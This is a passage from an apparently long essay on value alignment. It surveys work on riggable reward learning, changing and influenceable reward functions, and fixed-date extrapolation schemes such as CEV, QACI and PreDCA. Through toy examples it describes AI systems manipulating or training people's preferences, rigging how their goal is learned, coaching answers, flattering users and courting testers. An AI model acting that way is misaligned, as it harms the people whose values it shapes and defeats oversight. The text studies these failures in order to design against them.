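That is a reasonable attitude to accidents, but people need some standard for a nice place to live, and each attractor would come with its own. The survey has the same problem, because somebody must decide how to idealize the philosophers. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. The judge's standard would come from outside the attractors, but it would be that of one person living now. Unlike a bird, an AI that can predict where each starting point leads could also choose the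 starting point for the sake of the result.

Whether a self-endorsing option exists, whether it is the only one, whether repeated adjustment reaches it, and whether it has authority are therefore four separate questions. With 3p² − 2p³, there is more than one such option. With 1 − p, there is only one, but repeated adjustment fails to reach it.

Even if there is exactly one self-endorsing share and people always reach it, they may have no good reason to accept its authority. Suppose the AI's schools are so effective that everyone ends up wanting it to pave the whole region, whatever the region was like before. Then f(p) = 1 for every *p*, which is the easiest case for Banach's theorem, with *k* = 0. The only self-endorsing share is *p* = 1, where the whole region is paved, and a single adjustment reaches it from any starting point.

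## What does an AI do when it can alter the values it is scored by?

If designers score an AI by how well each plan satisfies the values people have afterwards, the AI can raise its score by changing the region to suit people's values or by changing those values to suit the region.

City and Wild show a mild version of this, because produced values favour Wild although the original residents would rather have City. Under a third plan, Contentment, the AI builds and repairs nothing and spends its whole budget training people to want whatever they have. Someone whose roof leaks, for example, learns to enjoy the dripping. The training contains no false statements, and reflection doesn't undo its effects.

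| Plan | Score from original residents | Score from the people it produces |
|---|---|---|
| City | 6 | 7 |
| Wild | 4 | 9 |
| Contentment | 0 | 10 |

An AI that maximises the last column picks Contentment. This takes no ill will or ambition, only a comparison of three numbers. Car Park requires the AI to lay some asphalt, but Contentment scores well whatever state the region is in, so once the AI has found it, the score gives it no reason to do anything else for the residents. Land and money limit how good a city can be, but people can learn to give even a leaking roof the highest rating on the scale.

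If the designers have put scores from different populations on one scale, the AI will compare them, even if the comparison is meaningless.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a present-day example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A program that recommends things to read or watch can do well by making its users' tastes more predictable instead of serving the tastes they already have.

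### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that are still learning their goal while they act on it. Its running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer permanently. Banking is easier to do well at, so it brings 10 points, while medicine brings 1. If the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", asking teaches it nothing, and it determines its career by choosing which parent to ask.

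This is rigging, which means steering the process that determines one's goal towards a goal that is easier to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process might have instead:

- **Unriggable.** Take every goal the agent might end up with, weight each by its probability, and add them together. The process is unriggable if this average goal is the same whatever the agent does.
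- **Uninfluenceable.** Facts about the world determine the goal, and the agent's actions can only help it find out what those facts are.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because if the facts determine the goal, the agent can't change what it should expect to learn. An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent decides the child's career by tossing a separate coin. Both answers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the coins disagree, the career still depends on that choice, and no fact determines it beforehand.

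An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that is assigned a colour by coin toss and has the goal of making that colour win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that its goal will be for the other colour to win. A white win and a black win are each still 50% likely to become the goal, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule and then deliberately loses.

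Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a larger set of possible worlds, that leads to the same best behaviour. But the uninfluenceable version may have very odd goals. In the two-coin example, in a world where both parents would say "banker", one version has the child pursue one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal.

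A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every goal it might have. In the earlier example, the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point under either goal. Under the banker goal, asking her is worth 9 points and asking the father is worth 10. Under the doctor goal, asking her is worth 0 and asking him is worth 1. Asking the father is therefore better by one point whichever goal is right. But a child who asks its mother becomes a banker and scores 9, while a child who asks its father becomes a doctor and scores 1. A child that maximises the reward it will end up with therefore asks its mother.

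Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, and that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of the candidate goals. The choice in the example depends on the exact numbers, but every riggable process has this weakness.

They then trained simple agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, the agent could have known from the start that its mother would say "banker". It still went to ask her before going back for the money, because only an answer it had received counted towards its goal. In another version, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent asked neither and took the money, because without an answer it still counted half the banker's reward. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor goal.

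An AI that plans a region could similarly raise its score by not consulting residents about a plan it expects them to reject, if the score counts only the answers it has received.

An AI that maximises the satisfaction of the values its plan produces faces a riggable process, since it can choose a plan for the values that result. Predicting people perfectly doesn't help, because the AI can still make that choice. It can't influence the starting values V_0 or the values people would have had without it. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback because Yudkowsky wants CEV to respond to objections people raise later, and an AI that can influence those objections can use them to steer its own goal.

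### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of a decision-making AI to cover values that change. In the standard model, the AI acts in a series of steps, each action changes the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores each result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which covers whatever affects their evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same event can then have several scores, and the model has no rule for choosing among them.

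In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can leave him alone or show him some, which turns him into a believer. At first, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Once he is a believer, he scores seeing the theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are the totals over three steps.

| Whose scores count | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him theories every time |
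|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a believer | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

In the third row, converting Bob scores -100 at the first step and 100 at each step after that. An AI that counts only two steps leaves him alone, because that scores 20 in total and converting him scores 0, but an AI that counts three steps converts him.

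Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she hates being nudged. Once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't like it. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, and no rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

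Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have. The last column applies each to the region, where doing nothing means leaving it wild.

| Objective | What it rewards | How it fails | Choice for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each step, by the person's values at that step | Converts Bob if the AI looks far enough ahead | Contentment, if the AI looks far enough ahead |
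| Final reward | The whole course of events, by the person's values at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, and converts Bob even if there is only one step | Contentment |
| Initial reward | The whole course of events, by the person's values at the start | Locks people in, and can make them miserable later | City |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the values the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing | Can't credit the AI with improving anyone's values, and can still cause harmful influence | Wild |
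| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, but the AI must leave people's values to develop as they would have without it | Often allows nothing but inaction | Wild |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the person's present values | Still allows quick manipulation, and makes the AI less useful | City |
| Privileged reward | The whole course of events, by one set of values that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the AI can still push people away from those values | Whatever the chosen values favour |
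| ParetoUD | Plans that no version of the person rates below inaction, and that the AI can't improve for one version without making another worse off | Often allows nothing but inaction | Wild |

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how initial reward can fail. A man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. An AI that maximises his initial values talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him at it, whatever he says later. An AI that maximises natural shifts reward does the same, because without the AI he would have gone on longing to be a poet.

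Real-time reward can lead to a choice as strange as the child's. In another of their examples, a person scores the AI's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. After the AI has influenced them, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction by five points both before and after, yet the AI influences them at every step but the last, because they score both options higher once influenced.

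ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, can still permit some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI may push Taylor into either career, because stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. In the region example, the original residents and City people both prefer City to Wild, but Wild people prefer Wild, so ParetoUD forbids City. It always permits inaction, because no one can rate inaction below itself. An AI following ParetoUD therefore leaves the region wild to satisfy the preferences of Wild people, which exist only if the region is left wild.

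Carroll and colleagues match several of these objectives to current training methods. Training a recommender system on clicks resembles real-time reward, since people click according to their current tastes. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished replies resembles final reward, since raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Learning a model of someone's preferences once and then optimising it resembles initial reward. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, including that the person who rates a reply is the person who will use the chatbot. Often they are different people, so the incentive may be to influence the rater.

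### Looking less far ahead

Converting Bob benefits the AI only from the third step, so designers might be able to solve the problem by shortening the AI's horizon, the stretch of time over which it counts rewards. In the region example, suppose City earns 7 points a year from the start. Contentment earns nothing for twenty years, because residents hate the training, and 10 points a year after that. City has the higher total for the first 66 years, so a horizon of 66 years or less favours City and a longer one favours Contentment. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

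But a short horizon can also make influence more attractive. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and leaves people disillusioned later, so an AI that counts only the next click has no reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. A video site might never plan, and always recommend the video that its model predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, then retrain the model on the sessions that follow. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions become accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same recommendations as planning the whole session in advance.

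### How far the result reaches

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They support this with small invented examples. One example is enough to show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They say only that a straightforward solution may not exist, and their results don't rule out some other objective that works.

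The argument from Bob and Diana is more general because it covers any rule that uses only the numbers. But a designer could give the AI other information too. The reward functions in the model are whatever the best available method learns from people's feedback, so they reflect people's false beliefs and passing moods. The idealization procedure E would correct any of Bob's new opinions that rest on falsehoods and might leave Diana's liking for exercise unchanged, which would distinguish the two cases. E wouldn't help with City and Wild, where the values still differ after it has been fully applied.

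Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) under privileged reward, as a proposal to optimise one special set of values. This fits only if idealizing people's values gives the same result whatever the AI does. If the AI's actions can change the result, CEV amounts to initial reward when people's minds are read before the AI acts, and to final reward when they are read at the end.

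Several other assumptions matter too:

- The AI knows every reward function and how its actions change them. Without that knowledge the problem would only be harder, so this assumption makes the result stronger.
- The AI has some way of doing nothing. Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on it, and it is hard to say what doing nothing means for an AI that already runs the trains.
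- Scores from different versions of a person share a common scale. Real-time and final reward need this, as do natural shifts and constrained real-time reward. Initial reward and ParetoUD don't.
- People can't directly score a change in their own values. Diana can't report that she would like to be fitter but objects to anyone working on her without asking. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding such meta-preferences would help the model to capture which influence is legitimate.

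They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A friend might well nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But the comparison with an AI is limited, because Diana's friend can't redesign her town and she can find another friend.

### Influence as a means and as a side effect

Suppose an AI builds City because the original residents want it. Living there turns them into City people, but the AI gains nothing from that change, since the plan would still score 6 if they kept their original values. By contrast, Contentment scores 10 only because it changes people's values, and would score 0 if it didn't. One way to test whether an AI is seeking influence is to recalculate its score with people's values held fixed and see whether it would still choose the same plan.

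By this test, an AI that maximises produced values is also seeking influence when it picks Wild. If values stayed at their starting point, Wild would score 4 instead of 9 and City would score 6 instead of 7, so City would score higher.

Farquhar and colleagues make the idea precise with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can have an incentive to control people's preferences only if some chain of arrows runs from its action, through those preferences, to its reward. They propose to remove that chain from the calculation by having the AI score each action as if people's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. An AI that scored Contentment this way would have to use the opinion of people it hadn't trained, so it would gain nothing by training anyone.

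The AI can still change people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots, but which you can fumble with or even use as a mallet without opening. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves when influences reach them from many directions. That is much less likely in a region where one AI decides where everybody lives and whom they meet.

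Accidental influence can also be systematic. An AI that builds the same kind of city in a thousand regions pushes a thousand populations the same way, even if its score ignores how their values change. An AI that ignores its effect on people's values has no more reason to avoid harming them than to exploit them. If only Derek's original ambition counts, his misery as a poet doesn't affect the AI's score.

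This is why Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on that objective makes people's values develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing, whether or not the AI gains from the difference. This definition also covers building City for the original residents.

The remedies therefore address different problems. Cutting the chain through people's preferences and scoring every plan by starting values both remove the AI's reason to seek influence, but neither limits side effects. Shortening the horizon prevents influence that takes longer than the horizon, but not clickbait or side effects. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD do limit side effects, because they depend on what happens to people and not on why the AI acted. However, both also forbid City, which the original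 residents would have welcomed.

Cutting the chain is also difficult in practice. Designers can't learn from experiments alone how people's preferences would have developed beyond a single step. Farquhar and colleagues note that working this out requires a causal model of the people concerned, so the safety of the method depends on assumptions about how people change.

### Proposals from 2026

Kanwal and Tran adopt the idea of a changing reward function but object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of aiming for neutrality. Their AI would maximise an estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on what it may do to the person along the way.

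One of these limits caps the conflict between the layers of someone's preferences, for example when working longer hours to support a family damages family life. Another caps how dissatisfied the person would be when they look back with the preferences they have at the end. Contentment passes both because its residents want what they have at every level, so they have no inner conflict and look back without regret. Judging by final preferences has the same weakness as final reward, so protection depends mostly on other limits that Kanwal and Tran call for, on manipulation and on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. Somebody has to decide how much of either is too much, and their mathematics, which they describe as a starting point, doesn't yet answer that.

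*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns about the opposite mistake, building a system that holds firmly to its users' past preferences. Values also change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden changes in circumstances, so such a system becomes steadily less aligned with its users. Flattery can hide this, because users have less reason to notice the problem if the system keeps agreeing with them, and it might continue for a long time before anyone complains.

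In all these examples, the AI gains by making people easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) suggests that a system that learns what each user wants could also gradually shift those wants in ways that benefit a business or a political campaign. The paper calls this "preference laundering", because the system's own objectives end up looking like the user's wishes. Such users might become harder to satisfy, for instance by always wanting the next product. A company could use the method of Farquhar and colleagues to remove this incentive too, but it would give up whatever it earns by changing what its customers want.

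## Can the AI extrapolate from people as they were at a fixed date?

An AI can't gain by changing its target if the target depends only on the past. Designers could therefore have the AI read people's minds once, before it acts, apply the idealization procedure E to what it finds, and judge every option by the resulting values, V_0. This is the initial-reward objective with idealized values in place of raw ones.

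For the region, City then gets 6 and Wild gets 4, while Car Park and Contentment both get 0, so the AI builds City. V_0 always starts from the same minds, so it is the same whichever plan the AI is considering. This breaks the circle, provided E gives a single answer for those minds.

V_0 takes the future into account because it is a standard for judging outcomes, and how people will feel is part of an outcome. The idealized original residents know that life in Wild would make people love forests, and they still score Wild at 4.

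But Arbital describes CEV as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, which, taken literally, lets the AI affect V_0 by choosing what to learn. Suppose a survey of the river would show that City will flood, and that the original residents would then score City at 3. With the survey, the best plan is Wild at 4. Without it, City still scores 6, so the AI does better by skipping the survey. Defining V_0 by the facts, whether or not the AI knows them, removes this incentive and gives the AI a reason to do the survey.

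### Four ways to fix the starting point

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a philosophical reason for keeping the standard fixed. Its example is a pill that would make you think it right to secretly murder twelve-year-olds. It would be absurd to call the pill harmless on the grounds that the murders would be right once you had taken it. On Arbital's view, the pill wouldn't change what is right, just as a pill that makes you miscount the apples on a table wouldn't change how many there are. When someone uses the word "right", it refers to the result of extrapolating the mind they have at that moment. Arbital calls this result a logical constant because, like the answer to a sum, it is fixed even if nobody has worked it out yet. An AI could learn about it by running an approximate extrapolation on a good model of the person's mind.

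If people had learned to count differently, they would be asking a different question about the apples, but the answer to the original question would be the same. Living in Wild similarly changes what the residents mean when they ask what is right. This rules out defending Wild on the grounds that it will have been right once people love it. However, Wild's residents have their own constant, and Wild was right by that constant. The theory gives each person at each moment a standard that no pill can alter, but it leaves open which moment an AI should use.

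CEV extrapolates from the people who exist now, but "now" could mean when the AI's instructions were written or when the AI acts on them. Similarly, a builder whose contract requires him to follow the mayor's instructions might have to obey the woman who was mayor when he signed it, or whoever is mayor when he does the work. An AI that extrapolates from people as they were at a fixed date needs the first reading, and its designers would have to specify it.

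In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. In the version in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the value of a world is how good a particular person would judge it to be after idealized reflection. Christiano defines the goal using a program that would return a score if it could run for an impossibly long time. The program models human minds directly and lets them deliberate until their views have settled. The AI can't change what a mathematical definition implies, any more than it can change the value of pi, so it can only estimate what the program would return.

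A powerful AI might be unable to reason about anything so abstract, and the imaginary deliberators would live in circumstances unlike any real person's. Christiano doesn't consider the scheme an adequate solution. He claims only that, as far as he knows, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Arbital points out another gap. An AI with a score for every possible world would still have to work out which world an action would lead to, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. Arbital suggests delegating this question to the AI as well.

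Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) bases an AI's goal on one day in one person's life. The AI sends its user a very large random file, called the question, and does nothing else until she replies. She thinks for a day and sends back a file. From then on, the AI's goal depends on what she would have answered if the question had been different, such as a request for a mathematical description of human values. If an imagined user needs more than a day, she can write notes, which another imagined user receives as her question, and so on until one of them says the answer is ready. Because the real day is over, the AI cannot change how she would have spent it.

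The random file is a label for locating the user and contains no information about her values. It is long enough that it should appear in only one part of the universe, so the AI can find her by finding the file. The post *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a function that would split a world into the file and everything else, so that the file could be replaced with a different one. The post says that in other worlds the function would nearly always return "garbage", and expresses the hope that the cases where it works will outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson set out the proposal mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

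Critics of QACI doubt that anyone can say exactly what would have happened if the file had been different. They also worry that an accident could corrupt a very long chain. A million days in, an imagined user might spill coffee on her keyboard, and the AI could take the resulting gibberish as its goal. Leake proposes asking a thousand slightly different versions of the question at each step and filtering out the garbled replies. The user also fills the role of E, so the result depends on how well one person (or a few, in some versions) can work out what everybody else would want.

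Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) doesn't need a date or a label. It relies on her mathematical theory for working out which programs are running in a universe, which of them are agents, and what those agents are trying to achieve. The AI first looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the engineer who switched it on, and also her cat if it could have chewed through the power cable, so the AI then has to pick out the humans. It infers what they want from how they behaved before it existed, and combines the results. If someone always takes a window seat, the AI should conclude that they like windows, because a goal that listed every seat number would fit equally well but be needlessly complicated. The altered version of a person doesn't count as a precursor, so the AI gains nothing by altering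 people.

The definition may miss the people who built the AI. If the AI is certain that the engineer was going to build it, supposing that she didn't contradicts its beliefs, and the test breaks down. Kosoy suggests running the test with a vaguer set of beliefs. She also says she has no concrete plan for the part that recognises humans. PreDCA has no separate idealization step. It relies on the simplest account of someone's behaviour to describe their values without their mistakes, which is doubtful because a prejudice can be very simple.

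### A fixed target and changeable evidence

Even if V_0 is fixed, the AI has to find out what it is. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the original residents' idealized values favour City by 6 to 4, and a 40% chance that they favour Wild by 6 to 4. If it builds City without asking anyone, it can expect a score of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. If it asks the residents first, and their answers are honest and correct, it will build the right one and score 6, a gain of 0.8 points.

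Suppose the AI could instead coach everybody to say "City". If it understands what it has done, it learns nothing from the answers. It is still only 60% sure and still expects 5.2 points, so it loses 0.8 points by coaching. Armstrong and colleagues would call this learning process uninfluenceable, because the AI can discover the goal but not change it.

But designers could easily make the mistake of scoring the AI by what residents tell it, rather than by what the answers indicate about V_0. The AI could then collect 10 points by coaching people to report that they love Contentment. Although the designers intended a fixed target, the AI would be maximising a number it can change.

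An AI with no such incentive could still be misled. After twenty years in City, people may sincerely remember always loving the theatre. If the AI trusts those memories, it will overestimate how much the original residents cared about theatres. To correct for this, it needs to know how City changes people's memories, but it can't watch the same people grow old without City. Evidence from before the date, such as diaries, votes, purchases or brain scans, doesn't have this problem. But E may have to cover questions that nobody asked at the time, and the AI can't ask the original residents once they have died.

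PreDCA goes furthest here because it removes the channel through which people would tell the AI what they want, so the AI can't tamper with their answers. But people then lose a simple way to tell the AI that it has misunderstood them.

### Idealized people who know about the AI

People given full information might know that an AI is extrapolating them and adjust what they ask for. This problem arises in Arbital's discussion of a case where 90% of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, would choose a world in which they could own artificial beings and hurt them. Arbital suggests extrapolating everyone first, then extrapolating only the people who contributed to the project and letting them accept or reject the whole result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore others' welfare if it had the power to. If the contributors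 reject that too, the AI shuts down.

Arbital adds that if any extrapolated person worries about this check, the AI should delete the worry and extrapolate them as if they had never had it. Otherwise, it says, the check would have "a UDT influence" on the extrapolation and on the actual future. UDT is updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows whatever policy works out best overall, counting the cases in which someone is only predicting what the agent would do.

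Suppose the majority would most like unlimited slavery, but knows that the contributors would reject it and might just tolerate a milder form. If the majority asks for the milder form and the contributors accept it, the check has let through something nasty from people whose real wishes it would have stopped. It has also given the contributors more power than Arbital's proposal was meant to give them. They were supposed to answer only yes or no, but they have influenced the details of everyone's future because the majority changed its request to avoid a no.

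The contributors could also be strategic, rejecting a decent result that they score at 6 because they expect the second attempt to give them 8. So Arbital's proposal also excludes those calculations, and the contributors judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

The same problem could undermine a fixed date. The minds come from before the AI acted, but E might give them information about what the AI will do. Suppose the AI will predictably flood several villages unless V_0 favours paving. Idealized residents who foresee this might ask for paving to save the villages, and the AI's later conduct would then have affected a reading taken years earlier. Designers could prevent that by telling the idealized residents what each plan would be like, but not which plan the AI will choose or how it will use their answers. It also helps if E directly works out what people care about instead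 of asking them, because then they have no request to exaggerate. QACI can't easily do that, since its result is what a person decides to write down.

Threats could also come from elsewhere. The post *an argument against indirect normativity* claims that Christiano's scheme faces an objection that Christiano agreed was serious, but it deliberately doesn't state the objection. In the comments, one person warns that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take over an AI whose designers hadn't prepared for it. Another replies that the people deliberating inside the goal could refuse to bargain with anyone until they had learned to do it well. The unstated objection is hard to weigh, but people with unlimited time to deliberate would be able to think about threats.

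Deleting a worry can also change a person's values. Someone who hates the thought of an AI checking their wishes may also want privacy for everybody, and it isn't obvious how to separate the worry from that value. A very well-informed mind might also infer from other facts that there must be a check. Arbital gives the instruction but no method for carrying it out.

### Choosing the date

Any particular date is arbitrary, but so is the closing date for a voters' register. The AI can test how much the choice of date matters by calculating V_0 for many different days. If City comes out ahead on 350 of the last 365 days, the designers' choice hardly matters. If the lead keeps changing, they shouldn't claim that people's starting values favour either plan.

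Manipulation before the date is a more serious problem. If everyone knows that the AI will extrapolate from people as they are on 1 January, a paving company has until then to make residents fond of asphalt. E will correct any lies the company tells, but it may not remove the fondness. One answer is to pick a random day from a period that ended before anybody had heard of the scheme, so that nobody could have prepared for it. This leaves the AI with older evidence and excludes anyone born since. Someone also has to choose the period, and it shouldn't be a developer who could pick a time when their own views were popular.

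The AI might also influence people before the date. Developers talk to a system for months before finishing it, and a system that expected people's values to be read at a later date could start trying to win over its testers before then. The date therefore has to come before the AI's first contact with people. Kosoy's rule of looking at behaviour from before the AI existed would ensure this if every AI had a clear beginning, but it is less clear how the rule applies to a system that developers made by gradually retraining an older one.

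A fixed date does not remove the influence of older AI systems. Some people will have spent years talking to a flattering assistant by the time the AI reads their minds.

No population has ever been free of outside influence. Parents, priests and advertisers shaped people's values long before chatbots did. But this influence doesn't make the method circular, as long as this AI's decisions don't affect the values used to judge them.

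That is a fair reply about the circle, but it is less reassuring when the same company makes both systems, because the company could use this year's assistant to shape the people whose minds next year's AI will read. Moving the date back to early 2022, before ChatGPT, would exclude most of that influence, but not the influence of social media feeds. It would also leave out every child born since.

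### People who come later

Arbital discusses what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, according to Arbital, the AI would have arranged glorious deaths in battle. An AI that extrapolated from their values might have reached a different answer. In Arbital's example, the Greeks look at that result in advance and are horrified by the lack of glorious deaths.

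This is a good answer if the Greeks loved battle because they were wrong about what wars achieve or what happens to dead heroes. But perhaps part of that love would have survived full information, as the love of forests does in Wild. In that case, an AI that extrapolated from the Greeks as they were at a fixed date would still be arranging battles.

Arbital's reasons for choosing people now alive would eventually favour their descendants instead. It leaves out the dead partly because they can't object, and it includes young children and others without power partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. But 150 years after the reading, unless someone has cured ageing, the AI will be counting only the values of people who have died.

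Suppose those descendants are restless and, after full reflection, prefer Wild to City by 7 to 4. An AI that follows V_0 keeps them in City anyway. It may consider their complaints, but only as evidence of what people wanted 150 years earlier. Kosoy lists a similar problem among PreDCA's weaknesses. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the right people and their goals, it will defer to its users only as far as those goals require.

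Constitutions also bind people who never agreed to them, but the living can usually amend a constitution.

### Starting values that defer to later people

The best reply is that the original residents may not want to rule their descendants. Many parents want their children to choose how to live. Yudkowsky notes that people may not want their extrapolated volition to do things in their name that their future selves will predictably regret. Arbital says that if our descendants would predictably want something else a million years from now, we ought to take that into account. If people have such wishes after reflection, V_0 already includes them.

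The original residents' wishes to defer must be about people who are different, not just better informed. If later residents changed their minds only because they learned new facts or heard better arguments, E would have given the original residents the same facts and arguments, and V_0 would already include the change. Deference adds something only where E doesn't reproduce the change, so the original residents must want later residents to have their way even without thinking them any wiser.

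This doesn't reintroduce the circularity. Suppose a mother wants her daughter to have whatever career the daughter ends up wanting. The right career depends on how the daughter develops, but the mother's wish stays the same. Similarly, V_0 can depend on later people's wishes as facts about each plan, like its cost or its rainfall, and still be a single standard for judging every plan.

But it can bring back the incentive to influence people. Suppose the earlier scores of 6, 4 and 0 measure how well each plan fits what the original residents want for the region, apart from any deference to later residents. Let *d* be the weight the original residents give to how well later residents like the plan they live with. A plan's full starting score is then (1 − *d*) times its earlier score plus *d* times the score later residents give it when they live with it.

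| Plan | Original residents' own preference | Score from the people it produces | V_0 if d = 0.25 | V_0 if d = 0.6 | V_0 if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 6 | 7 | 6.25 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Wild | 4 | 9 | 5.25 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Contentment | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

City wins if *d* is below 0.5, Wild wins between 0.5 and 0.8, and Contentment wins above 0.8. The arithmetic is the same as in Pettigrew's average of earlier and later selves, but here the weight comes from the original residents' own idealized values, so designers don't have to choose it. The residents would also have to decide how to compare their own wishes with their descendants' satisfaction, although they might not have an answer.

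With *d* at 0.9, the AI trains everyone to enjoy a leaking roof, even though it judges every plan by the same fixed standard. In this example, V_0 rewards satisfaction regardless of its source. If they thought about it, most people would presumably say they wanted their descendants to live in their own way, not in a way an AI had trained into them. V_0 can include that preference too, because it evaluates a plan's whole history, including any training. If it counts later satisfaction only when people came by it in a way the original residents accept, Contentment goes back to 0. V_0 has to use the original residents' view of acceptable influence, since the AI could train later residents not to mind.

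Partial deference gives the AI an incentive in the other direction. Suppose the original residents care mostly that their descendants get what they vote for, which is worth 5 points, but would also like the vote to go to City, which is worth another 2. A vote for City then scores 7 and a vote for Wild scores 5. If the descendants are going to vote for Wild, the AI gains 2 points by persuading them to vote for City instead, as the residents, now dead, would have preferred.

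If the original residents didn't care how the vote went, the AI would have no reason to interfere, though it might still swing the vote by accident when it decided where to put the railway. If V_0 instead includes a 3-point penalty for steering the voters, a steered vote for City scores 4, and the AI does better to accept a free vote for Wild, which scores 5.

The original residents could defer more cautiously by letting later people block a plan but not add to its score by loving it. Yudkowsky similarly gives distant extrapolated selves a strong power to stop things and much less power to demand them. Under this rule, Contentment would stay at 0 however much people enjoyed it. The AI would no longer gain by making people delighted with a plan, but it could still gain by making them too placid to block one. If restless residents were about to block City, the AI could protect City's 6 points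 by dulling their restlessness, unless V_0 also counted against that.

All of this depends on what the original residents would think about kinds of influence that most of them have never imagined. The AI would have to estimate their views from very little evidence, and it would get some of them wrong. If it searches thousands of ways to influence people and picks the one with the highest score, it is especially likely to pick one that the residents would object to more than it estimated.

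## Can the AI use the values people would have had without it?

People's values would have kept changing after the fixed date even if nobody had built an AI. Children would have disagreed with their parents, and people in some towns would have got tired of traffic. An AI that follows starting values therefore holds people to opinions they would have dropped on their own.

A different proposal keeps those ordinary changes and leaves out only the ones the AI causes. The AI predicts how people's minds would have developed without it, applies the idealization procedure E to the predicted minds, and judges every option by the resulting no-AI values, V_N.

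Suppose that, without an AI, the region's residents would have built a few hundred houses and one bad road, and that after living this way for some years they would have come to score City at 3 and Wild at 6.

| Whose idealized values | Score for City | Score for Wild |
|---|---|---|
| People before the AI acts (V_0) | 6 | 4 |
| People as they would have been without the AI (V_N) | 3 | 6 |
| People after the AI leaves the region wild (V_Wild) | 2 | 9 |

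An AI that follows V_N, the values people would have had without it, leaves the region wild, whereas one that follows their starting values builds City. No plan can change what would have happened without the AI, so V_N is the same for every plan and the AI gains nothing by trying to change it. Contentment no longer benefits the AI either, because people who never had the training would still hate a leaking roof.

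The last two rows differ because a region without an AI isn't the same as a region that an AI keeps wild, and only one of the two regions has the bad road.

### The envelope

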